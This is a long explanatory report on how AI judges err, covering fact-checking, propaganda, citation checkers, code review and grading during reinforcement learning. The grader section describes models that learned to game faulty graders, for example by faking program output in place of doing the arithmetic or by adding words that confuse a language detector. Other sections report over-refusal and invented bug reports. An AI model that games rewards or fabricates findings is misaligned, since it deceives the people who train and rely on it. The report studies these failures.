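On older events, the instruction to verify made all five models tested more likely to give the planted false answer. They often gave it on questions they had answered correctly under the baseline prompt. They also did worse when the passage was true, mostly because they declined to answer. On a question about a political caucus, o4-mini gave the false answer after reading the false passage and declined to answer after reading the true one. Without the instruction, it had answered correctly both times.

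The likely reason is that the prompt asked for a check but also gave the passage priority over the model's own knowledge, and a fluent, consistent falsehood can pass a check for relevance and consistency. Lai and Huang tried to separate the two instructions on 902 newer questions. All five models tested adopted more falsehoods when the prompt gave the passage priority without asking for a check. They adopted fewer with the full "verify" prompt, though often only slightly fewer. The prompts also differed in other wording, so this comparison isn't conclusive.

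On newer events, three of the six models gave fewer planted answers when told to verify, but they rarely found the right answer instead. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped giving a planted answer, it declined to answer in 243 cases and answered correctly in four. The instruction lowered its rate of planted answers by 10.7 percentage points and its accuracy with true passages by 15.6 points. If half the passages a judge reads are false, the instruction is worthwhile if adopting a falsehood is more than about 1.5 times as bad as losing a right answer. If a tenth are false, adopting a falsehood has to be more than about 13 times as bad.

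Another prompt warned the models that the passage might be misleading and told them to put their own knowledge first. On older events, it restored between 82.5% and 98.9% of the right answers that "verify" had displaced, and it hardly changed accuracy with true passages. On newer events, Lai and Huang tested it only with o4-mini, which still gave the planted answer 75% of the time. A judge with this instruction might also reject accurate reports of an event like Maduro's capture, because its own knowledge would be out of date. The developer should therefore use the instruction only for claims about the period the model knows.

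### Propaganda and planted sources

The models in FutureBench received one passage with no named source, whereas a chatbot with web search can compare several. The American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, on *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). They chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They asked six popular chatbots two questions about each story, one neutral and the other assuming the story was true.

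The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. For example, when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic Ukrainian monastery that Russia had shelled, all six rejected the premise. The first page of ordinary search results left falsehoods unchallenged more often than the chatbots did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both, and Microsoft Bing's summaries usually failed to debunk the stories.

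The remaining quarter included muddled answers as well as false endorsements, because NPR counted both as failures. Meta AI, for instance, repeated a fake report that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, and attributed the report to a French magazine that never published it. It added that it couldn't find official confirmation, but only six paragraphs in. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context.

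Every story in the test was false, so a developer would need true stories of the same kind, equally surprising and recent, to find out whether the chatbots lean toward wrongly doubting or wrongly affirming.

Planted sources seem to cause some of the failures. Claude was more likely to cite state-aligned sites in answers that failed to debunk a story. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher interviewed by NPR, has found that AI tools make more mistakes on subjects where questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Metales and Grabenheinrich let a model learn claims that contradicted its knowledge whenever a trusted source supported them. This worked well until they planted sources for 30% of the lies about known facts. Lies then made up 65 of every 1,000 claims the model learned, compared with 41 when an AI judge worked alone. A developer who corrects a judge's doubt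 about news by telling it to believe its sources therefore has to control which sources count.

The language of a question can change which sources a chatbot finds. When NewsGuard asked DeepSeek in Mandarin how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, the chatbot cited Russian state media for the false claim that more than a third of the population had signed. When asked about the petition in English in an NPR test, ChatGPT warned that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. The two tests used different chatbots, so language may not explain the whole difference.

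Refusals complicate the comparison further. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer. A refusal leaves readers without help, but it withholds a verdict and does much less to spread the falsehood than an endorsement would.

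Western chatbots also used to decline more often. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) tested five older models on 61,514 claims and found that GPT-4o was the most accurate but wouldn't classify 43% of the claims. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that chatbots' rate of spreading false information doubled in a year, after companies made them answer more questions and gave them web access. Some of that rise may reflect more willingness to answer, not worse judgment. A developer comparing two versions of a judge should therefore count withheld verdicts separately from both kinds of error.

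### Fake pictures and lenient graders

Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fakes and false claims that were circulating online, and most of the mistakes it lists are false endorsements. Grok, ChatGPT and two versions of Gemini called an AI-generated picture of the Earth from the Artemis II space mission real. Grok and ChatGPT mistook a fire in Glasgow for one in Tel Aviv. Both versions of Gemini still called the Artemis picture real after Full Fact had published a correction.

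The list also includes the opposite error, rejecting something true. Gemini 3.1 Pro called genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates AI-generated, and Grok denied that Zohran Mamdani was the mayor of New York. So the same chatbot can accept a fake video and deny a plain fact. Full Fact started from misinformation, which gave the chatbots many more chances to endorse a falsehood than to deny a truth, so its list can't show which error is more common in everyday use.

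A developer's instructions can also make a judge lean toward one error. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested how well 16 small models judged whether an answer was right when given a correct answer for comparison. The best, Phi-4, agreed with the answer key 89.6% of the time. The researchers then told some judges to be lenient or strict. The lenient instruction lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 87% to 77%, apparently because it began accepting wrong answers that looked like reasonable attempts. The strict instruction lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy from 88% to 76% when it reasoned at length, because it second-guessed correct answers. Neither instruction changed the accuracy of Qwen3-14B's quick verdicts by more than about 0.1 percentage points.

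Taking a majority vote among several models didn't help much. The best panel of three scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for Phi-4 alone, because the top judges made mostly the same mistakes. Voting would also help little if all the judges on a panel doubted recent news.

### What good evidence changed

Matthew DeVerna, who led the experiment with forty headlines, has since tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. The models had to give each claim one of PolitiFact's six labels, which run from "True" to "Pants on Fire". *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, summarises the results.

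The models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 from memory alone on macro F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives each of the six labels equal weight. Extra reasoning added only 0.06 on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, but Google's models often failed to find useful pages. When the researchers gave the models the most relevant summaries from a database of PolitiFact's own articles, scores rose by 233% on average, and the best setup went from 0.27 to 0.90.

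The gain suggests that lack of evidence was a bigger problem than poor reasoning. But the models were graded against PolitiFact's own verdicts, so a model that found the matching article could often copy the answer. Most of the claims were old, and the result doesn't show how well a model would judge a claim that nobody has checked. The score also doesn't show the direction of a mistake or its size, so calling a true claim "Pants on Fire" counts the same as calling it "Mostly True".

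In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for each verdict several times without evidence, and counted a model as confident in a verdict if it gave the same one every time. They then showed the model misleading evidence if it had been right and accurate evidence if it had been wrong.

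| When the model was confident | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Kept a right verdict against misleading evidence | 72% | 30% |
| Corrected a wrong verdict after accurate evidence | 41% | 31% |

Misleading evidence made Llama give up a right verdict 70% of the time, while accurate evidence corrected a wrong one only 31% of the time. DeepSeek resisted misleading evidence much better. Accurate evidence corrected it 67% of the time when it had been wrong and unsure, but it kept most of its confident mistakes. A developer choosing between such models needs both rates, because a model can appear resistant to propaganda simply because it rarely changes its verdicts.

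### Setting thresholds for a known lean

Suppose a developer has tested a judge on reports of recent events and on claims that a viral picture is real. The judge underestimates how likely the reports are to be true and overestimates how likely the pictures are to be real. The developer wants to affirm a claim only when it is at least 80% likely to be true.

| | Recent events | Viral pictures |
|---|---|---|
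| Claims rated 50% that turn out to be true | 90% | 20% |
| Real probability when the judge's rating is 80% | 97% | 50% |
| Rating at which the real probability is 80% | 31% | 94% |

The actual odds are nine times the judge's odds for recent events and a quarter of the judge's odds for pictures. The developer should therefore have the judge affirm reports of recent events that it rates above 31%, but pictures only above 94%. A single cutoff of 80% would make the judge deny many true reports and affirm pictures that are as likely to be fake as real. These figures assume that, within each category, the judge's odds are off by the same factor at every rating, which the developer should check near each cutoff.

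Pooling the two kinds of claims would hide the problem. If the test contained equal numbers of each, 55% of the claims rated 50% would be true, and the judge would look almost perfectly calibrated.

Changing the threshold helps only if the judge can already tell true claims from false ones to some extent. Without a search, a model trained in 2024 cannot tell the real raid on Caracas from an invented raid on another capital, so a lower threshold would make it affirm both. For claims about events after the judge's training, the developer should make it search before giving a verdict and answer "unsure" if the search fails.

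## Reviewing citations, papers and code

When an AI reviews references, papers or code, a person usually checks what it flags. Flagging sound work is a false debunking, and missing a fault is a false endorsement. Each flag also takes up the checker's time, so the developer has to decide how many are worth raising.

### Fake references

Language models sometimes invent references, and some of these are published. Kim and colleagues cite an audit that found invented references in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. HALLMARK, their test of reference checkers, contains 2,526 bibliography entries, of which 1,036 are genuine. The rest are fakes of 14 kinds. Most of these are genuine records that the researchers altered, and only 108 come from published papers. A single lookup is enough to catch the simplest fakes, such as a DOI (a paper's permanent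 identifier) that leads nowhere. Real titles with a word or two changed and real papers listed with another paper's authors were among the hardest for almost every model to catch.

The researchers compared 13 independent checkers, 12 of them language models working from memory and one a program that only looks up DOIs. Individual checkers wrongly flagged between 4% and 70% of genuine references. The table applies some of the results to 10,000 references, of which 2% are fake.

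| Checker | Fakes caught | Genuine references flagged | Right flags | Wrong flags | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup | 21.8% | 4.3% | 44 | 421 | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 95 | 490 | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 183 | 1,578 | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 167 | 4,028 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 182 | 6,880 | 3% |

As calculated earlier, only about 16% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's flags would be right (95 of 585), and no other independent checker did better. The DOI lookup raises fewer wrong flags, but it misses so many fakes that a smaller share of its flags would be right. DeepSeek-V3.2 catches about as many fakes as Claude Sonnet 4.6 but wrongly flags more than four times as many genuine references, so there is no reason to choose it.

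The 2% figure is a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.7's flags would be right about 3% of the time if 0.5% of references were fake, and 72% of the time if 30% were, as might happen among references someone already suspects.

The error rates also vary with the prompt and over time. Rewording the prompt changed a model's rate of wrong flags by 10 to 37 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7% of genuine references in May 2026 and 15% in September, with the same prompt and model name. A conference that wants to use a checker should therefore measure the checker's error rates itself, shortly before using it.

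### Missing from a database, or too new

One cause of wrong flags is treating a paper's absence from one database as proof that it doesn't exist. When Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.1 search several databases, it caught 97% of the fakes, up from 84%, but its wrong flags also rose, from 41% to 48%. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing, although no database lists every paper.

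To isolate this habit, the researchers had a simple program look for each title in three databases and compared three rules for flagging it.

| Flag a reference if it is missing from | Fakes caught | Genuine references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| At least two | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| All three | 25.1% | 4.9% |

A reference's absence from any one of the three databases is almost no evidence that it is fake, because fakes are only 1.15 times as likely as genuine references to be missing. If 2% of references are fake, such an absence raises the probability of a fake to 2.3%. Absence from all three raises it to about 9%. But flagging only references that are missing from all three misses most fakes, since a real title with the wrong authors is still in the databases. A checker also has to look for contradictions between the reference and the database record.

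A search that fails because of a technical fault is no evidence that a citation is fake. During the study, for example, one database rejected the researchers' access key. A checker that records such a failure as "no record found" wrongly casts doubt on the citation.

The other cause is doubting papers that are newer than the model's training data. This is why GPT-5.1's rate of wrong flags rose from 41.1% to 75.9% on papers from 2024 and 2025, and was 99.3% on papers from 2025 alone. GPT-5.4, whose training data ends 11 months later, wrongly flagged 57% of the 2025 papers and 28% of the 2024 ones, so a newer model helps but doesn't solve the problem. Two Claude models did no worse on recent papers than on older ones. They may have been better at judging unfamiliar papers, or their training data may have included these records.

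### Two remedies

One remedy is to remind the model that its knowledge has a cutoff date and tell it to answer "uncertain" if a reference might be newer than that. Kim and colleagues tried this on four models.

| | Wrong flags on recent papers | "Uncertain" on recent entries | "Uncertain" on older entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.9% → 0% | 94% | 53% |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.9% → 0% | 99.8% | 95% |
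| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.5% → 47.0% | 19% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.6% → 9.7% | 49% | 9% |

The percentages of wrong flags exclude entries where a model gave no verdict. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3 stopped wrongly flagging entries mainly because they stopped giving verdicts, even on old papers they could have judged. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 became much more cautious about recent papers but hardly more cautious about older ones, but it left about half of the recent papers for a person to check.

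The second remedy is a two-stage check. A rule-based program called bibtex-updater compares each reference with several databases and passes only the cases it can't settle to a language model that can run more searches. In medical screening, by contrast, the second test examines the suspicious cases. The program settled 882 of 1,119 entries by itself. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, the system caught 99% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the genuine references. On a second set of entries, it wrongly flagged 5.8% of the genuine references.

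Kim and colleagues wrote bibtex-updater and developed it alongside the test's categories of fakes, so they treat these results as an upper limit and leave them out of their ranking. Even with these results, if 2% of citations were fake, only 26% to 35% of the system's flags would be right.

### Rejecting papers at ICLR

The machine-learning conference ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026. ICLR had warned authors that they were responsible for anything an AI wrote for them. According to ICLR (2026), its automated checker looked up each paper's references in several databases and on the web, and had a "significant false positive rate". For example, it flagged references in which authors had translated foreign-language titles into English.

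ICLR's area chairs, who oversee the reviews, looked at the flagged references first. Its programme chairs then checked all of them again, so at least three people reviewed each flagged paper. Authors could appeal if ICLR rejected their paper for a confirmed fabrication.

Human checks were essential, because small error rates add up over a reference list, as they do over repeated mammograms. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of genuine references and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one reference in 92% of honest papers that cite 50 works.

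An author whose paper is wrongly rejected loses a publication, perhaps after months of work, and may look dishonest. A late rejection can be worse. In 2026, ACL, a computational linguistics conference, rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted, when some authors might have booked their travel. It later decided that these papers had to go through the normal resubmission process. These rejections weren't wrongful, because ACL's human experts had confirmed that the papers cited references that didn't exist, but a mistake at that stage would have done the same harm to an honest author.

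A fake reference in print wastes the time of readers who look for it and leaves the claim it was cited for without evidence. ACL also warns that such references spread as other authors copy them, but a publisher can correct a reference list later.

A fake reference is more serious when it gives reason to doubt the rest of the paper. The blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) asks whether conferences should retract papers with a fake reference or let the authors correct them. If the authors never read the works they cite, their conclusions deserve less trust too. The fake is much weaker evidence against their research if they only used an AI to format the bibliography and it garbled one entry.

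Suppose that wrongly rejecting an honest paper is 50 times as bad as printing one fake reference. By the threshold formula, the conference should reject a paper only if a reference in it is at least 98% likely to be fake. A reference flagged by Gemini 2.5 Pro is 16% likely to be fake. Suppose also that a person who checks the flag confirms 99% of fakes and, by mistake, 1% of genuine references. One confirmation raises the probability to 95%, which is still too low. A second, independent confirmation raises it above 99.9%.

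Several human checks are therefore reasonable. But they aren't independent if everyone searches the same databases, so it would also help to ask the author for a copy of the cited work, which an honest author can usually provide. One check is enough for a milder response, such as asking the author to correct the entry.

### Invented bugs and missed bugs

In code review, the claim being judged is that a program does what it should. An AI reviewer that catches more bugs can also invent more. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to hide bugs in code written by ChatGPT, and trained a version of GPT-4 to point them out. This early AI reviewer, OpenAI's CriticGPT, caught many more of the hidden bugs than experienced human reviewers did, even though the humans spent about 50 minutes on each example. It also raised many more imaginary or trivial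 problems than they did. People who started from CriticGPT's comments and edited them invented fewer problems than CriticGPT alone and still found about as many real ones.

Longer reviews caught more bugs but also contained more false claims. The researchers could adjust the length, but they didn't know which balance between the two was best.

When OpenAI later built the code reviewer in its Codex programming tool, it accepted somewhat more missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*). Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, but that is only a rough guide to how many were right, since people sometimes act on bad advice and ignore good advice. The researchers worry that teams will take a review with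 no comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

A test can easily exaggerate how many bugs a model invents. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models short programs and asked whether each did what its description required. The models rejected more correct programs when they were asked for an explanation and a corrected version as well as a verdict. In nearly half of the explanations for these rejections, the models claimed a flaw in the program's logic, and in another 14% they relied on a requirement that wasn't in the description.

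Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the study with six newer models. When asked for an explanation and a fix, the models rejected 20% of the programs originally scored as correct, compared with 61% in the first study. But some of those programs weren't correct. The tests for one of the three collections never ran, so every program that loaded passed. Farrag examined 135 supposedly correct programs that at least one model had rejected and found 77 defective, though some failed only on extremely large numbers.

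With corrected labels, the models rejected 3.7% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict, and 5.9% when also asked for an explanation and a fix. They missed about 1% of the buggy programs either way. The true miss rate may be higher, because Farrag looked hardest for hidden defects in the programs that models had rejected. The table applies these rates to 100 programs, 10 of them buggy.

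| | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy programs rejected | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Correct programs rejected | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Flag precision | 75% | 65% |
| Fixes that pass the tests | none | 9.2 |

The longer review wrongly rejects two more programs but provides nine working repairs, which is worthwhile if a programmer looks at each one. Applying the repairs automatically would be risky, because when the models rejected a correct program, 29% of their "fixes" failed the tests or didn't run.

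Short programs with clear descriptions are an easy case. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of the instruction files that programmers write for AI agents. Even the AI reviewers that wrote detailed comments, OpenCode and Claude, raised less than 4% of the concerns that people raised. OpenCode praised one file for its correct folder structure, although the file referred to a folder that didn't exist.

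The paper also describes a fault that two AI reviewers supposedly invented. They told an author to update a file because Java 25 was the latest long-term support version, while the human reviewer had confirmed that it was Java 21. But Java 25 was released as a long-term support version in September 2025, so the AI reviewers may have been right by the time they ran. As in Farrag's study, somebody has to check the answer key before counting a flag as false.

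Invented security flaws have already done harm. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that the software project curl permanently ended its rewards for finding security flaws after AI-generated reports pushed the share of reports that were confirmed below 5%. In the paper's own tests, more than 80 AI agents, including some assigned to find objections, agreed that the encryption software OpenSSL had a particular flaw, but a single practical test showed that the flaw didn't exist.

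### Alarms and assurances

AI reviewers often work with notes from other programs, and they don't question all of these notes equally. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models pairs of functions (short sections of a program) from real software. One function in each pair had a security flaw, and the other was the same function after programmers had fixed it. Each function came with notes from an automatic analysis. Some notes gave a false assurance that the flawed version had a safety check when it didn't, and others raised a false alarm that the fixed version lacked a check when it had one.

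The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the flaws when given accurate notes, but 64% when given false assurances about the same parts of the code. False alarms increased the share of fixed functions that it correctly called safe from 67% to 79%, because they made it look for the check, which it then found. It disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers and false assurances in only 28%.

Seven other models showed the same pattern on average, and for four of them, false assurances significantly reduced the share of flaws they found, by 13 to 19 percentage points. But kimi-k2.6 called most functions unsafe regardless of the notes, and qwen-plus disputed assurances somewhat more often than alarms.

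It may be harder to confirm that a check is missing than to find one that exists. But when Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to verify each note separately, it rejected 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. So it could spot most false assurances but usually didn't check them. The researchers suggest that a model has something to search for when it reads an alarm, but takes an assurance as a reason to move on.

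Telling the model to treat assurances as unverified claims raised the share of flaws found from 64% to 82% in the first test, but on new functions the improvement was much smaller and could have been due to chance. It worked better to check each note against the code in a separate request, then show the reviewer which notes the code contradicted. On new functions, this raised the share of flaws deepseek-chat found when given false assurances from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were accurate. For qwen-plus, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant.

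A false report that code is safe may be more dangerous than a false alarm, so a developer should guard against both. If a tool reports that code is safe, the system should verify that report before the reviewer sees it.

### How many flags to raise

Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for deciding whether a possible bug is worth mentioning. Let p be the probability that the flag is right, S the harm prevented by catching a real fault, V the cost of checking a flag, and F the further harm done by a false one. The flag is worth raising when

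pS − V − (1 − p)F > 0, which means p > (V + F) / (S + F)

The time spent checking, V, counts against every flag, because someone has to check the correct ones too. Suppose a fake reference does as much harm as losing 60 minutes of someone's time, checking a flag takes five minutes, and a false flag does no other harm. A flag is then worth raising if it is at least about 8% likely to be right.

To estimate what share of references are fake, someone should check a random sample, including unflagged ones, and record how long each check takes. If the sample contains enough fakes, it also gives the AI's two error rates. If fakes are rare, a separate test with known fakes is needed to measure what share the AI catches.

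**The extra flags are a better comparison than the average.** In the stream of 10,000 references, 10% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's flags are right. Compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro, it raises 1,176 more flags and catches 88 more fakes, which is only 7.5 more fakes per 100 extra flags. The table gives the checking time per fake caught at different base rates.

| Share of references that are fake | Gemini 2.5 Pro: minutes per fake caught | Switching to Claude Sonnet 4.6: minutes per extra fake caught |
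|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 110 | 256 |
| 2% | 31 | 67 |
| 5% | 15 | 29 |

If catching a fake is worth 60 minutes of the checkers' time, the conference should use Gemini 2.5 Pro at a base rate of 2% and Claude at 5%. At 0.5%, it should use neither. The same comparison works for two settings of a single model, such as a cautious prompt and a more suspicious one.

**People need enough time to check the flags.** At a base rate of 2%, checking all of Gemini's flags takes about 49 hours, and checking all of Claude's takes 147. Suppose the conference has 60 hours, enough for 720 flags. If the checkers picked 720 of Claude's flags at random, they would find about 75 fakes, fewer than the 95 they would find by checking all of Gemini's. They should find more if they start with the flags Claude is most confident about. Nobody should treat the unchecked flags as findings.

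**The calculation should include the harm from flags that people wrongly confirm.** Suppose again that a wrongful rejection is 50 times as bad as a fake reference, and that one human check wrongly confirms 1% of false flags. Each false flag then does, on average, half as much harm as a fake reference, or 30 minutes' worth. This raises the required probability from 8% to 39%, and none of the checkers in the first table qualifies. A second, independent check before any rejection lowers it to about 9%, ignoring the little time that check adds.

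The developer should repeat the calculation when the material being checked changes. For example, if authors learn that a conference checks references, they may correct their own before submitting. The base rate of fake references then falls, and checkers spend more time finding each one that remains.

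## Grading other AI systems' answers and reports

When an AI judge grades another model's answers during training, its verdicts change how that model behaves, even if nobody reads them. Accepting a wrong answer is a false endorsement, and rejecting a correct one is a false debunking. AI judges also assess what AI systems report about themselves while working, such as that a task is done or that something dangerous is happening.

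### How a verdict becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. In the version that developers commonly use for maths and programming, the model answers each question several times, and a grader gives a reward of 1 to each answer it accepts and 0 to each answer it rejects. The training program then adjusts the model so that answers with rewards above the average for that question become more likely and answers with rewards below it become less likely.

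Suppose a model gives eight answers, two of them correct. With an accurate grader, the average reward is 0.25, so the correct answers are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. If the grader rejects one of the correct answers, training makes that answer less likely, along with the six wrong ones. If the grader accepts a wrong answer, training makes that mistake more likely. If all eight get the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question.

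On average, a correct answer earns 1 minus the false debunking rate, and a wrong answer earns the false endorsement rate. The difference between them is the signal factor:

J = 1 − false endorsement rate − false debunking rate

For example, a grader that accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones gives correct answers an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.2, so J, the difference, is 0.7. A perfect grader has a J of 1. When J is zero, right and wrong answers get the same average reward, so the model can't learn from the grades. When J is negative, wrong answers get more reward than right ones, so training makes the model worse.

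Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rate or Fate?* They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write Python programs and flipped some of an accurate grader's verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the test problems on the first attempt. Each figure in the last column is the average of five training runs.

| Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | J | Problems solved after training |
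|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model scored 1.4 points lower with the grader that made only false endorsements than with the one that made only false debunkings, though both graders had a J of 0.3.

The base rate may explain this. The model was wrong most of the time, and the strict grader rewarded only correct programs. The lenient grader rewarded every correct program and 70% of the wrong ones, so at the start only about 17% of its rewards went to correct programs. If the model had been right 90% of the time, the lenient grader would have had the advantage, because all its rejections would have been correct, while 86% of the strict grader's would have been mistakes. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that late in training, a model improves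 faster with a grader that never rejects a correct answer. The extra harm from false endorsements may therefore occur only in models that still get most answers wrong.

### Random errors mostly slow learning

In their October 2026 survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi conclude that a grader's error rate matters less than whether the model being trained can learn to trigger the errors. Random errors, which it can't learn to trigger, mostly slow training down. In one of the studies, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which gives a J of only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72% on a maths test, compared with 76% when the rewards were accurate.

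Some models tolerate wrong rewards less well. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong, even though J was 0.4. In another study in the survey, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model, though the training setup may account for part of the loss.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21 points on a maths test after training with random rewards, compared with 29 points after training with accurate ones. This is strange because random rewards have a J of zero, so the model should have learned nothing from them. Models from other families gained little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers still disagree about the cause, though some suspect the Qwen model had already seen the test questions. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so the finding that random errors do little harm may not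 hold as well for other models.

### Errors the model can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied errors that follow a pattern. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and built specific faults into an otherwise accurate grader. When the grader had no faults, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

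One faulty grader accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly", and another accepted any answer that contained "python". Gupta and Joshi report final scores of 64.3% for the "Certainly" grader and 0.6% for the "python" grader, compared with 85.6% for an accurate grader.

The difference came from what the models learned along with the word. Models that learned "Certainly" began their answers with it and then mostly worked through the sum properly. Once nearly every answer earned the reward, the rewards no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and the models stopped improving. Models that learned "python" wrote something that looked like a computer program and made up its output. Training rewarded this habit, and they stopped doing the arithmetic.

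Egashira and colleagues then tried many triggers, each three word pieces long. The outcome depended largely on how often the model already used the phrase and whether its answers containing the phrase were better or worse than its other answers. A phrase that went with bad answers ruined training if it was common, but usually disappeared before doing any harm if it was rare.

A grader's starting error rate was a poor guide to how well the models trained with it would do. One grader accepted any answer close enough to the right one, and training stalled. The researchers then halved the range by accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer, either above or below it. This grader made fewer mistakes at first, but the models ended up worse, probably because the rewards pushed their answers in one direction.

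Using an accurate grader at every tenth step was enough to rescue most runs that would have stalled, but the researchers had to use it at every second step to prevent a collapse.

False debunkings did less damage, even when they were very common. One grader rejected every answer written in English, which at first was nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both models then learned the arithmetic, though with a delay. But if a grader rejects every possible answer to a question, the model can't get around it and learns nothing from that question.

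Some false endorsements are harmless too. A lenient grader is dangerous mainly when a model can find and exploit its weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which incomplete tests accepted faulty programs during a model's training. This raised the model's rewards by about 8 points but hardly changed its accuracy on new problems.

### Correct answers in an unexpected form

Rule-based graders compare the model's final answer with an answer key, and they often reject correct answers that are written differently from the key. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, examined 226,000 maths answers that one such grader had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. The grader's flag precision, the share of its rejections that were right, was therefore at most about 61%. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, not of all correct answers. The most common causes of these wrong rejections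 were differences in language, formatting and notation, such as giving a range as an interval when the key used an inequality.

A grader's settings strongly affect how many correct answers it accepts. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of widely used maths graders accepted between 54% and 95% of answers that were mathematically identical to the answer key.

Xu and colleagues trained a small language model to recheck every rejected answer, then compared training with and without it.

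| Score after training | Rule-based grader alone | With the second check |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, hard-to-grade questions | 58.6% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, average of four tests | 51.8% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, hard-to-grade questions | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average of four tests | 57.2% | 60.0% |

Most of the improvement was on questions whose answers are hard to grade. On the other three tests, the average gain was only 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second. The researchers had also chosen training questions on which the rule-based grader was known to make this mistake, so the benefit might be smaller on ordinary questions.

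The second check can only turn a rejection into an acceptance, so it can remove false debunkings but also add false endorsements. Gupta and Joshi point out that nobody reported how many false endorsements it added. The overall gain suggests there were too few to cancel the benefit.

Entirely replacing the rules with an AI judge can make grading worse. In one comparison in the survey, a rule-based grader rejected 10.4% of correct answers to a maths test and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of about 0.90. An AI judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of about 0.50.

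A grader may also deserve more trust when it rejects an answer than when it accepts one. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that when a language model checked its own answers to olympiad problems, nearly all its rejections were right, but it caught only 9% to 13% of the wrong answers. The paper proposes treating the rejected answers as wrong and the accepted ones as unproven.

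### Why the hardest questions may suffer most

A model learns from a question only if the grader accepts some of the model's answers and rejects others. On a hard question, only one of the model's answers may be correct, and if the grader rejects it, the model learns nothing from any of them.

Suppose the model gives eight answers to each question and the grader wrongly rejects half of the correct ones.

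| Chance that an answer is correct | Useful groups, accurate grader | Useful groups, faulty grader |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 98% | 94% |
| 5% | 34% | 18% |

The same fault wastes few of the easy questions but nearly half of the hard ones that the model could have learned from. The model also has the most left to learn on those hard questions.

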